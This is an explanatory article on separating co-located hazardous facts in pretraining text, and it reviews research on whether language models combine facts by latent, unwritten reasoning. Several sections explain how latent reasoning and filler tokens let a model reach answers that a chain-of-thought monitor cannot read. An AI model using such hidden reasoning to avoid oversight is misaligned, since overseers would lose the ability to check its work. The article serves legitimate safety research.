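# Separating hazardous facts that appear together in pretraining documents

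## The proposal and the terms it uses

Separating hazardous facts is a possible safety measure for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer would search a model's training text for documents that contain dangerous pieces of knowledge together, then split those documents or remove some or all of their text. The model might still learn each piece, but if the idea works, the model would no longer combine them to reach an answer without writing out its reasoning. The idea draws on experiments in which models combined two invented facts without written reasoning when both had appeared in one training document, but failed when the facts came from different documents.

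The proposal is motivated by concern about misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such help is usually called uplift, which means the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from using a model.

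### Pretraining, documents and training sequences

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a corpus that can contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as often the most demanding stage in computation and data. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining and developers have difficulty removing it afterwards, so there is a general case for changing the data rather than the finished model.

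A corpus consists of documents, each a single text such as a web page or a paper. The model processes them in training sequences, which are stretches of text of limited length. At each position in a sequence, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, using only the earlier tokens in that sequence. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

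Developers often pack several short documents into one sequence and split a long document across several. The model can use an earlier fact in a sequence to help predict a later one, but it can connect facts in different sequences only through the parameters that both helped to shape. Co-location here means that two facts appear in the same document, which usually puts them in the same sequence too.

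### Two hops, in writing or in silence

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) illustrates combining facts with a harmless question, "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" Answering it takes two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The song is the head entity (e1), Lennon is the bridge entity (e2), and Ono is the answer entity (e3). The bridge entity connects the two facts but is not named in the question. If r1 stands for "the performer of" and r2 for "the spouse of", then e2 = r1(e1) and e3 = r2(e2), so the answer is r2(r1(e1)). Any question with this structure is a two-hop question.

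A model can answer the question in two ways. It can write a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer, and state there that the performer is Lennon. The name is then in the model's context, so the model only has to look up the second fact. Or it can reply "Yoko Ono" at once, using latent reasoning, which means getting from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to Ono inside the network without writing down the intermediate step.

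Models are much worse at the silent version. Balesni and colleagues note that models often fail when they must answer immediately, even when they can answer each single-fact question. A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model combined two facts, because some web page may say outright that Ono married the singer of "Imagine", and a model that has memorised this sentence needs no second hop. The cleanest experiments therefore use invented people and places, which the model cannot have read about before.

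The difference between written and latent reasoning matters for safety because people or other models can read a written chain of thought and intervene. Latent uplift is uplift from answers that the model reaches by latent reasoning, without writing out how it combined the facts. A filter on the final answer might still catch it, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought would have no written reasoning to check.

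### The argument in five premises

Nobody seems to have set out the case for separation in full. Put together from its parts, it runs as follows.

1. Language models latently combine mainly facts that shared a training document.
2. Some danger lies in a combination of facts and not in the single facts.
3. Once the facts sit in separate documents, a model or its user cannot easily recombine them, or can do so only where someone can see it.
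4. Developers can find the relevant documents and alter them.
5. Altering them costs less useful knowledge than the alternatives do.

If all five hold, developers can reduce latent uplift at an acceptable price by breaking up co-located hazardous facts.

The first premise needs the word "mainly" because it would be false if it claimed that models never join scattered facts. It can only be a claim about how often and how reliably they do. Balesni and colleagues found no latent combination of two invented facts from separate documents, but they did find some when one of the facts was real and the model had learned it in pretraining. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model trained only on the distances between an unnamed city and other known cities could say, without a chain of thought, that the city was Paris.

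A surprise office party illustrates the second premise. One colleague knows that somebody has booked a table for twelve on Friday, and another knows that Friday is Ana's birthday. Neither fact reveals the surprise alone, but together they do. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) applies the same definition to models that take both pictures and text, where harm is compositional if each part is benign but the pair is not. To build test cases, its pipeline has a model write questions that must look entirely ordinary to a reader who cannot see the accompanying picture. How much real danger has this structure is a separate question. Splitting a document does not help when a single fact is dangerous by itself, because that fact stays in the corpus.

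Under the third premise, the proposal can succeed in two ways: either recombining the facts is hard, or someone monitoring the model can see it happen. A company that runs a model on its own servers can read the chain of thought. An open-weight model, however, is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain without supervision, and Casper and colleagues stress that nobody can monitor its use centrally. For such models, only the difficulty of recombination counts. Even where a company does monitor the chain of thought, it can miss recombination, since Balesni and colleagues found that models can combine facts that appear together in the prompt without writing out their reasoning. A user who looks up both facts and pastes them in has undone the separation without retraining anything.

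Finding the documents is probably harder than finding documents on a dangerous topic, which is already difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists cost, filter errors, damage to dataset quality and the number of languages on the internet as obstacles to ordinary filtering. Separation adds the problem of knowing which facts must not appear together. A set of n facts has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 1,000 individually harmless facts form 499,500 pairs, not counting combinations of three. Listing the pairs also doesn't identify the ones that matter. *UnUnlearning* (2024), a paper on the limits of removing knowledge from models, points out that the inferences a piece of benign knowledge will allow are not always obvious.

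The last premise compares separation with its alternatives, so it can be false even if separation works. The alternatives are document filtering, which leaves whole documents out of the training data; token filtering, which hides selected words from the model during training or does not train it to predict them; and unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. If one of these already removes the danger with little loss of useful knowledge, separation adds little. There is some evidence of this for filtering. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, report that it cut a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to a chance baseline and preserved its beneficial capabilities. Separation is more likely to help in fields where useful and harmful knowledge are closely entangled. Casper and colleagues give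 computer security as an example, since attack and defence draw on much of the same knowledge, and they treat the value of filtering there as an open question.

### Splitting, removing part and removing all

"Breaking up" a document can mean any of three operations, which have different results. For example, a short biography of John Lennon might mention that he performed "Imagine", married Yoko Ono, and grew up in Liverpool.

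Splitting the document produces one text with the song and another with the marriage. Both facts stay in the corpus, as does the mention of Liverpool. The split removes only the facts' co-location and whatever a reader would have gained from seeing them side by side. It may not achieve even this, because the model still processes the two texts together if they end up in the same training sequence.

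Removing part of the document could mean deleting the sentence about the marriage. The facts about the song and Liverpool would stay in the training data, but the marriage would stay only if another document mentions it. If none does, the model loses that fact as well as its connection to the others.

Removing the whole document also removes its harmless content, such as the material about Liverpool. Here too, the model may learn the two facts elsewhere, perhaps separately or together in another biography.

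The distinction affects what the evidence can show. Suppose a model trained without the biography cannot name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". It may have learned both facts but be unable to combine them, as the proposal predicts, or it may never have learned about the marriage. Only the first explanation would support separation, and the two-hop question alone cannot distinguish between them.

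Almost all published work is about removal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) drops whole documents to suppress proxy knowledge, which is less sensitive knowledge that researchers measure in place of truly dangerous knowledge. The first stage of its filter checks whether a document contains two or more terms from a blocklist. This check is meant to recognise a topic rather than find co-located facts, and a document can be on the topic without containing any particular pair of facts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens within documents. Developers also combine the two approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that remove some content and redact other content, with sensitive personal information scrubbed from all the pretraining data. None of these methods splits a document and keeps both halves.

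### Where the idea appears in public

The nearest public statement of the proposal is a December 2023 comment by the user aog on *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (2023), a post by scasper on the forum LessWrong that argues for research on models that lack capabilities they do not need. aog objected that most work on unlearning aims to erase the influence of individual training examples. If a hazard comes from identifiable examples, aog wrote, a developer could perhaps just delete them before training. The harder case is hazardous knowledge that a model can put together from many individually innocuous examples, as it might after training on ordinary textbooks.

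Bogdan Ionut Cirstea replied that deleting the identifiable examples could still help in the harder case. Without them, the model might have to reason more explicitly, for instance in a chain of thought, which could be easier to monitor. Cirstea cited theoretical papers on problems that models cannot solve without a chain of thought.

This short reply contains the visible half of the third premise and takes the second from aog, but it lacks the rest. Cirstea wrote about removing hazardous text, not splitting it, and nothing in the comment depends on which facts share a document. The role of shared documents comes from later experiments by Balesni and colleagues. They drew lessons for researchers who want to rely on reading a model's reasoning, but did not turn this finding into a safety measure. Commenters on *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, the post that presents their results,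 argued over why invented facts behave differently from real ones and whether success within one document counts as reasoning, but none suggested keeping hazardous facts apart.

As of December 2026, it appears that no one has published a proposal to separate hazardous facts in a language model's pretraining text, or a test of doing so. The closest item on a current research agenda comes from Casper and colleagues, who list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that has passed a filter. Cost may partly explain the lack of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on pretraining data as expensive and error-prone, with slow feedback.

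Work on images has come closer. Thorn, a child-safety organisation, recommends that developers keep child-related content separate from adult material in image, video and audio training sets. The reason given in principles that Thorn published, and that ten companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to in April 2024, is that some models can combine concepts. The experimental method is older and comes from research unrelated to hazards. *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning* (2019) removed every training image whose captions contained a chosen pair of concepts, kept the images with only one of them, and measured how often the model produced the missing pair.

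The most direct test of separation so far, also on images, is evidence against it. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained image generators on pictures of people with blonde hair and pictures of people in eyeglasses, but none that showed both. Given enough training data, the models still produced blonde people in eyeglasses. This result casts doubt on the third premise, but it does not settle the question for text. A prompt for a blonde person in eyeglasses names both attributes, so the model only has to draw them together. A two-hop question, however, leaves out the bridge entity, which language models often fail to identify without writing out their reasoning.

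## What happens when two facts share a training document

The main evidence that co-location matters for text comes from one set of experiments. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, the first version of their paper on two-hop questions, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught language models facts about invented people. The two facts needed to answer each question appeared in separate documents in one condition and in the same document in another. Both conditions used the same test questions.

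The researchers taught the facts by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a much smaller amount of chosen text. Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that they can repeat it with the same facts arranged differently. Pretraining a new model for each arrangement would take far more.

### Russ, Hay and Showing

The invented people are characters in a fictional saga called "Spouses". Each set of facts is a triplet of names (e1, e2, e3), where e2 is the spouse of e1 and e3 is the birth city of e2. In the paper's running example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. Many of the people and cities have ordinary English words as names because the researchers wanted each name to be a single token for Llama 3, one of the models they tested.

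Each triplet yields four question-answer pairs. Two cover a single fact each (who Russ is married to and where Hay was born). The other two both ask in which city Russ's spouse was born. One answer mentions Hay before giving the city, Showing, and the other is just "Showing".

For 450 of the 693 triplets, the "demonstrated" set, the model trained on all four pairs, so it saw many two-hop questions answered correctly with and without a chain of thought. For the other 243, the "undemonstrated" set, it trained only on the single facts, and the researchers held back the two-hop questions for the test. They hoped the demonstrated triplets would teach the model a general way of joining facts that it could apply to the undemonstrated ones.

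Templates turned each pair into 30 paraphrases to help the model learn the fact rather than a single wording. That makes 450 × 4 × 30 = 54,000 training pairs from the demonstrated triplets and 243 × 2 × 30 = 14,580 from the undemonstrated ones, or 68,580 in all. The model trained on each of these once. For an undemonstrated triplet such as Russ's, some documents stated the marriage and others the birthplace, but none mentioned both Russ and Showing.

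Balesni and colleagues ran this test on two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four learned the single facts and did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write a chain of thought. When they had to answer directly, they all dropped to chance, and Llama, which had answered the single-fact questions perfectly, got none of the two-hop questions right.

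In the direct test, the researchers allowed Llama and Qwen to produce only names from the list of valid answers, so a misunderstanding about the answer format can't explain this result. They also checked that correct replies did not name the bridge entity, since naming it would have been a short chain of thought.

Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model that ranked Showing second among hundreds of cities would still score zero. The researchers therefore also measured the loss, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. A model that spread its probability evenly over 243 cities, for example, would have a loss of ln 243, or about 5.5. If Llama had partly learned the connection, its loss on the correct cities should have been lower than its loss on the same cities shuffled at random among the questions. The two losses were nearly identical throughout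 training for both Llama and Qwen. Mentioning Russ did not detectably help the models predict Showing, although they could name Russ's spouse and that spouse's birthplace when asked for each separately.

Llama's accuracy on direct answers stayed at chance when the researchers left out the training examples with a chain of thought, and when they left out all two-hop examples. In both cases, its answers with a chain of thought became much worse. Two attempts to fix the direct answers by intervening inside the network also failed.

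### Both facts in one document, or in the prompt

For the co-location test, the researchers rearranged Llama's training data so that the two facts of a triplet always appeared in the same document. A request to talk about Russ now had the answer "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in Showing." Everything else, including the held-out questions, stayed the same.

This time Llama named some of the right cities without a chain of thought. The paper plots its accuracy, averaged over three training runs, as a bar with no printed value and describes it only as "non-zero". The published text therefore supports the claim that accuracy rose above chance, but not that the model became reliable.

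In a second setting, the researchers did no fine-tuning. They put the facts from the relevant triplet and ten others into the prompt in random order, then asked the two-hop question. Llama again scored above chance. The model didn't have to recall either fact, since both were in the prompt, and Hay's birthplace could appear before the fact about the marriage.

Later studies disagree about how well models combine facts in the prompt, and two found poor results. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains distracting premises. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models that read three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and then had to give someone's birth year directly. Even the largest models, which had 8 billion parameters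 and had trained on a trillion tokens of general text, did not reliably beat the one-in-three score of a random guess.

Newer and larger models can do much better. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with their written reasoning switched off. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions of up to three hops, even among 16 decoy chains. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions, although they knew each individual fact. Accuracy also depends a good deal on the form of the task. Given an invented network of connected points, the same models could name a point two steps away only 9–40% of the time.

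The strong results are a problem for the separation proposal because current models combine facts best when the facts are in the prompt, where rearranging the training text has no effect.

### Other text between the facts

Two facts in a real document are rarely in neighbouring sentences. In an appendix experiment, Balesni and colleagues therefore put other text between the marriage and birthplace facts and trained Llama again.

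The experiments used two kinds of filler. The first was extra detail about the same couple: Russ's height, Hay's height and the fact that they go climbing together. The second was facts about other triplets. In the version with three extra triplets, the document lists four marriages and then four birthplaces, so text about other couples and at least one other city comes between the statement that Russ is married to Hay and the statement that Hay was born in Showing.

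| Training documents | Direct accuracy on two-hop questions | Loss compared with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts, side by side | Above chance | Better |
| Both facts, with details about the couple between them | Similar to side by side | Better |
| Both facts, mixed with 3 other triplets | Lower, but above chance | Better |
| Both facts, mixed with 10 other triplets | Chance | Slightly better |
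| Facts in separate documents | Chance | No better |

A commenter on the forum post about the paper put the published accuracy with three extra triplets at about 5%. With ten extra triplets, Llama picked the right city no more often than chance. Sharing a document still had a weak effect, because the loss showed that Llama gave the right city somewhat more probability than a random one.

Filler about heights and hobbies separates the facts without adding another city that could be the answer. Extra triplets also separate them, but add competing people and cities. Since the heights and hobbies did little harm, the competing people and cities were probably the main problem, although the experiment did not vary them independently of distance.

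An encyclopedia article or a scientific paper may mention dozens of people, places or substances. If the pattern holds for such texts, two items' appearance in the same long document is a poor predictor of whether a model will connect them. The premise that models combine facts that shared a document would then apply mostly to short texts and single passages. Fewer documents would be a concern, but splitting a long document would also achieve less than the two-sentence example suggests.

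### Association or reasoning

The same commenter questioned whether the same-document result involves reasoning. Llama may just have learned that certain names go with certain cities. In the two-sentence document, Showing is the only city that appears with Russ. A model that has learned this pairing can answer the question without using the marriage or Hay.

Adding three other triplets doesn't rule this out. The document then contains four cities, and a model that recalled the document's cities and picked one at random would be right a quarter of the time, far more often than if it guessed from the full list. Association would therefore produce both above-chance accuracy and a better-than-random loss. The commenter proposed comparing the model's score with the score expected from choosing at random among the suitable names in the document.

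One author sympathised with the view that success in this setting "probably doesn't count as true reasoning", and regretted that the team had not made the comparison. The commenter then reran the condition with three extra triplets and moved away from that view. Accuracy reached about 25% in one run, which the commenter took as a sign that training sometimes strengthens a mechanism for joining facts, but more often strengthens one for memorising them. The author replied that the paper reported averages because results varied a lot between runs.

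A model would score exactly 25% if it always remembered the right document and then guessed among the four cities in it, so the 25% result doesn't show whether the model uses the marriage. The commenter thought this comparison was too strict, since no model remembers perfectly, and suggested counting how often the model names a wrong city from the right document. If it named the correct city more often than each wrong city from the same document, it would have to be using the marriage. The discussion doesn't include this count.

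Yang, Kassner and colleagues tried to exclude association from the start in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They tested models on questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They dropped every question whose head and answer entities might have appeared together in training, because a model could then link Johansson to the United States without working out the year. By their standard, success on Russ and Showing would not count as latent multi-hop reasoning.

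The dispute matters less for safety, because a user who asks where Russ's spouse was born gets the answer, Showing, whether the model used association or latent reasoning. An answer by association is not strictly latent uplift, which requires latent reasoning, but it could help a malicious user just as much.

The dispute affects how much separation could achieve. If Llama learned an association, it in effect learned a third fact from the shared document, that Russ goes with Showing, and splitting the document would remove that fact. If Llama learned a general way of joining facts, it might apply that method to facts that never shared a document, and splitting would do less. The proposal therefore works better under the association reading, but that reading also limits what the proposal can prevent, since the model would mostly be repeating connections that some writer had already made by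 putting both facts in one text. Balesni and colleagues suggested that two-hop ability is limited to knowledge that "humans have already identified as related".

### How far the result carries

The proposal depends on two findings, and the second has weaker support. Four models failed when the facts were in separate documents, but the evidence of success with shared documents comes only from Llama 3 8B. That model is small by current standards, and the two facts were always a marriage and a birthplace. The 30 paraphrases also gave Llama many chances to learn each connection, whereas a real corpus may contain a particular pair of facts in only one document.

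Russ's marriage also always came before Hay's birthplace. The researchers chose this order to avoid the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that a model trained on a statement in one direction often cannot use it in the other. For example, a model trained on "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may fail to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" Balesni and colleagues expect a direct link from Russ to Showing to form only if Showing comes after Russ in the document. They did not test the opposite order, which is presumably common in ordinary text.

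Hay appears in just two invented facts, whereas a real person or city may appear in thousands of documents and in many roles. Another commenter on Balesni and colleagues' forum post suggested that a model trained on only two facts about an entity may never form a usable concept of it, and an author found this plausible.

The most serious doubt is whether fine-tuning is a fair stand-in for pretraining. Balesni and colleagues defend its use by pointing out that the reversal curse appears in both pretrained and fine-tuned models, which suggests that the two store facts in similar ways. Their later experiment weakens this defence, since Llama could combine an invented fact with one it had learned in pretraining. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) attributes the failure to the form in which fine-tuning stores a fact, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise argues that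 a different training method can substantially reduce it.

Fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, however. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled their models' pretraining data and found the same kind of failure. The models answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but could not answer two-hop questions about people who had never appeared in a text that combined facts about them. For people who had appeared in such texts, the models could also answer new questions that combined facts. This result is closer to the situation the proposal addresses, and it supports the idea that it matters which facts appear together in pretraining. But those texts combined the facts, which is more than placing them in the same document.

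Large models have also become much better at two-hop questions about real facts in the last few years. The forum post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of these questions without written reasoning, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. Some of the facts may have shared documents in pretraining, so the score does not refute the claim about co-location. Even so, a complete failure by models from 2024 is a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

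### How the claim changed

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, drew a much stronger conclusion than the current one. Balesni and colleagues wrote that models can combine facts without writing out their reasoning "only when" the facts have already appeared together. They called the failure to combine facts from separate documents the "two-hop curse", after the reversal curse, and conjectured that it was a general limitation of current language models.

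The researchers also saw support for this when they gave nine models two-hop questions about real people, companies and works. They counted only the questions for which a model knew both single facts. Without a chain of thought, the models got nothing right in more than half of the question categories. The researchers speculated that the successes came from categories whose facts had appeared together in pretraining. They did not check this against the training data, and the models could also have memorised common answers.

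The current version, from November 2025, has a new title and no longer refers to a curse. The experiment that combined an invented fact with a real one had shown that facts don't need to share a document for a model to combine them, so the paper now drops the "only when" and describes facts that appeared together as easier to combine. Balesni and colleagues also warn that an artificial experiment can hide an ability that a model has, and that facts that shared a document can make a model look better at reasoning than it is. In the forum discussion, one of them said that the team had expected something like the reversal curse and had perhaps "over-updated a bit" when the results turned out differently.

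The change of wording weakens the case for separating hazardous facts. If models could combine facts only after seeing them in the same document, splitting every relevant document would stop them from combining those facts when they answer without written reasoning. If shared documents only make combining facts easier, splitting lowers the chance of a correct answer, but these experiments can't establish by how much for facts learned in pretraining.

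## Facts combined without ever sharing a document

The word "mainly" in the first premise would be wrong if models also latently combined a large share of the facts that never appeared together in a training document. This is hard to test because a researcher has to find two facts that a model knows, then show that no document contains both, in a corpus of billions of documents that the developer has usually kept secret.

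### One invented fact and one real one

Balesni and colleagues got around the secrecy by inventing only one of the two facts. In the last of their four experiments, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on statements that connect fictional people with real things. One statement gave Scala as Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language. They then asked about the language without naming it, for example by asking who created Nadia's favourite programming language. Llama could have learned in pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. But no pretraining document mentioned Nadia, and the fine-tuning documents gave only the invented facts, so the two facts can't have shared a document.

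The experiment used 17 small datasets, each with about 20 invented facts of one type, such as people's favourite languages or countries of birth. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama on each dataset and asked 63 types of two-hop question in all, each combining an invented fact with a real one. Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without a chain of thought, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, compared with none when both facts were invented and came from separate documents.

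The 20% understates how well Llama combined the facts it knew. A model that doesn't know who created Scala can't name the creator of Nadia's favourite language, so perfect combination would have scored only about 65%. If all the correct answers came from questions whose real fact Llama knew, it combined the two facts in about 31% of those cases (20/65).

Llama never saw Nadia's name near Odersky's, so association, which complicates the same-document result, is not a plausible explanation here. If Llama had learned only which 20 languages were in the dataset and guessed among their creators, it would have been right about one time in 20. Its loss was also clearly lower on the correct answers than on shuffled ones, which would not happen if it knew only the list of likely answers.

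It is still unclear why one real fact makes such a difference. The model learned the fact about Nadia through fine-tuning and could still combine it with a real fact, so fine-tuning does not seem to store facts in a form that prevents the model from combining them. In preliminary experiments, Balesni and colleagues found that the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not explain the difference either. They left the question to future work.

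The result is weaker evidence against "mainly" than against "only" because the experiment had no matching condition in which the invented fact and the real one appeared together. Llama might have scored 25% or 60% in that condition, and the case for separation depends on that score.

### Real facts that never appear together

The previous section described how Yang and colleagues tried to exclude association. They used real facts for both hops and tested 41 models on SOCRATES, their set of 7,232 two-hop questions. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-4o was among the best of them.

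The researchers kept a question only if its head and answer entities never appeared together in any of 4.8 billion documents. These documents served as a proxy for the unpublished training data of most of the models. For example, a question might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a little-known footballer was born. If the footballer was born in 1971, the answer is Pablo Neruda, and the researchers could keep the question only if no document mentioned both the footballer and Neruda.

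Besides preventing shortcuts, this filter rules out co-location. A document containing both facts must mention the footballer from the first fact and Neruda from the second, so if no document mentions both men, none contains both facts. The filter is stricter than it needs to be to rule out co-location, because it also drops a question when a page mentions both men for unrelated reasons and never gives the year that connects them.

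The main measure is latent composability, which is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without a chain of thought, counting only questions for which it knows both single facts:

latent composability = (both facts known and two-hop answer correct) / (both facts known)

This keeps missing knowledge from being counted as a failure to combine facts. GPT-4o's latent composability was 7.6%, but it answered 92.8% correctly when it could write a chain of thought. So it knew the facts and could combine them in writing, but could seldom combine them without writing out the steps.

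GPT-4o's latent composability varied greatly between types of question, although the average appears to support the first premise. It was 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year, as in the Neruda example. The overall score is low because country questions were scarce. They made up at most 9% of the questions counted, which is the share they would have had if GPT-4o had failed every other question (7.6/84.5).

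The country result is a serious problem for separation. If a model combines 84.5% of fact pairs that never shared a document, putting two such facts in separate documents can lower its success rate by at most 15.5 percentage points. For facts joined by a year, separation could in principle prevent nearly all combinations. A developer would need to know whether hazardous facts behave more like facts joined by countries or by years, and no published work appears to address this. How often the bridge entity appears in ordinary text is a poor guide, because countries and years are both common.

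SOCRATES has two weaknesses as a test of co-location, which could bias its results in opposite directions. First, the training data of a model such as GPT-4o may include books, licensed text or web pages missing from the proxy corpus, so some pairs that seem separate may have shared a document. This would make the models look better at combining separate facts than they are. Second, the filter probably left a disproportionate number of obscure people and places, because famous ones appear alongside so many others. If a model recalls facts about obscure people less readily, its score will underestimate how well it combines separate facts about famous ones.

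### OLMo and its training sequences

For one model, OLMo 7B, Yang and colleagues did not need a proxy. The Allen Institute for AI published this open model's training data and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during pretraining. The researchers could search the training sequences for the head and answer entities, and see when in training OLMo learned each fact.

This left 110 cases in which OLMo knew both facts. It answered the two-hop question correctly in 13 of them, or about 12%. In 12 of these 13 cases, it first answered correctly only after it had learned both single facts, as one would expect if it was combining them. If it had been guessing or had learned the answer in some other way, it could just as easily have answered correctly before it knew both facts.

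Thirteen successes are few, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 7% to 19%. OLMo was also a modest model, even for 2024. Still, this check comes closest to the situation the separation proposal addresses, since it used real facts, ordinary pretraining and known training sequences. A rate of about one in eight fits the word "mainly" reasonably well, provided that OLMo combines facts from shared sequences much more often, which the check didn't measure.

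### Tesla's age and the periodic table

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the forum post with the 60% result for Gemini 3 Pro, kept shortcuts out in a different way, by writing questions that join facts people have little reason to connect. For example, Greenblatt asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. In other questions, Greenblatt turns a number into a year and asks who won a certain Nobel Prize or Academy Award that year, or uses the number to pick a US state by the order in which states joined the union.

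A three-hop question adds another step, such as the motto of that state. Greenblatt designed the templates so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The individual facts are easy for a strong model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing.

Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro (late 2025) scored 60% on two-hop questions and 34% on three-hop questions, while GPT-4 (2023) scored 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance with four hops. Gemini 3 Pro may have scored higher partly because it had learned more of the facts, since these scores count every question, whereas latent composability counts only questions for which the model has learned all the facts.

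The best scores depended on filler tokens, extra tokens with no relevant content. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, and the model then had to answer immediately. The numbers contain no hint about Tesla or radon, but the network does computation at each one, and later positions can use the results of earlier ones.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, with filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, with filler |
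|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. Filler also improves accuracy in open-weight models. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 two-hop questions, such as what the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana is. With filler, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%.

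Filler tokens matter for latent uplift because a monitor that reads a model's output would see only dots or a count to 300. But on four types of task, including these letter questions, Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values from the network's internal states 82–94% of the time. This requires access to those states, which the company running a model has but an outside reader of its answers doesn't.

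Gemini 3 Pro's scores are somewhat uncertain because Google offers no way to switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by supplying the start of the answer, limiting the reply to 20 tokens and counting any response that included reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt put the chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions are evidence against this, since a model that was reasoning should have answered some of those correctly too.

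The questions make shortcuts unlikely, but they don't establish that the facts never shared a document. Greenblatt judged by the content of the questions and did not search a corpus. A quiz archive or a long page about the number 86 could give Tesla's age at death in one place and radon's atomic number in another. The two facts would then be co-located by the strict definition. Such accidents are unlikely to explain a score of 60% across many combinations of elements, ages, prizes and states. The experiments with Llama also suggest that a model learns little about any one pair from a long document full of other names and numbers. But this argument rests on plausibility, whereas Yang and colleagues checked their questions against documents.

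Together, the two tests suggest that models have improved on questions whose bridge entity is a year, which GPT-4o almost always failed in SOCRATES. The bridge entity in many of Greenblatt's questions is a number or a year, and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered nearly half of the two-hop questions even without filler. The question sets differ too much for a direct comparison, and GPT-4o's low score on years may have had causes that Greenblatt's templates avoid. Even so, it would be unwise to treat the 5.7% as a lasting limit.

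Greenblatt also tested facts that a model has to add together. In January 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and proposed testing them on the sum of uranium's atomic number and Leonhard Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered correctly all 128 times. A harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini answered correctly about 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed every time. On a larger set of questions like this one, Gemini scored 36% and Opus 4.5 scored 7.3%.

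The model can answer the easier question by looking up both numbers independently and adding them, so the question has no bridge entity and is not two-hop. Greenblatt found that models generally do better on sums than on chains of the same length. The second premise concerns danger in a combination of facts, whether or not they form a chain. If a question names or clearly implies both hazardous facts, the model's difficulty with unnamed bridge entities therefore gives less protection.

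The choice of facts also affected the results. On a subset of two-hop questions about facts that Greenblatt considered more prominent in a model's knowledge, Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%. When a commenter asked which real threat would depend on facts that a model had never seen together, Greenblatt replied that the information an AI system would need to cause harm covertly is usually much more closely related than Tesla and radon. If hazardous facts are also closely related, tests on unrelated trivia may underestimate how often a model combines them. But closely related facts are more likely to have appeared in the same document, so Greenblatt's reply can support either side of the argument about separation.

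### Models released in 2026

When the models in *ImplicitHop* had to recall the facts from memory, their two-hop scores were in the same range as Gemini 3 Pro's. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to do much better. One tester gave Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 24 handwritten prompts, at least 20 times each, and told both models to give the final answer immediately. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any reply. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

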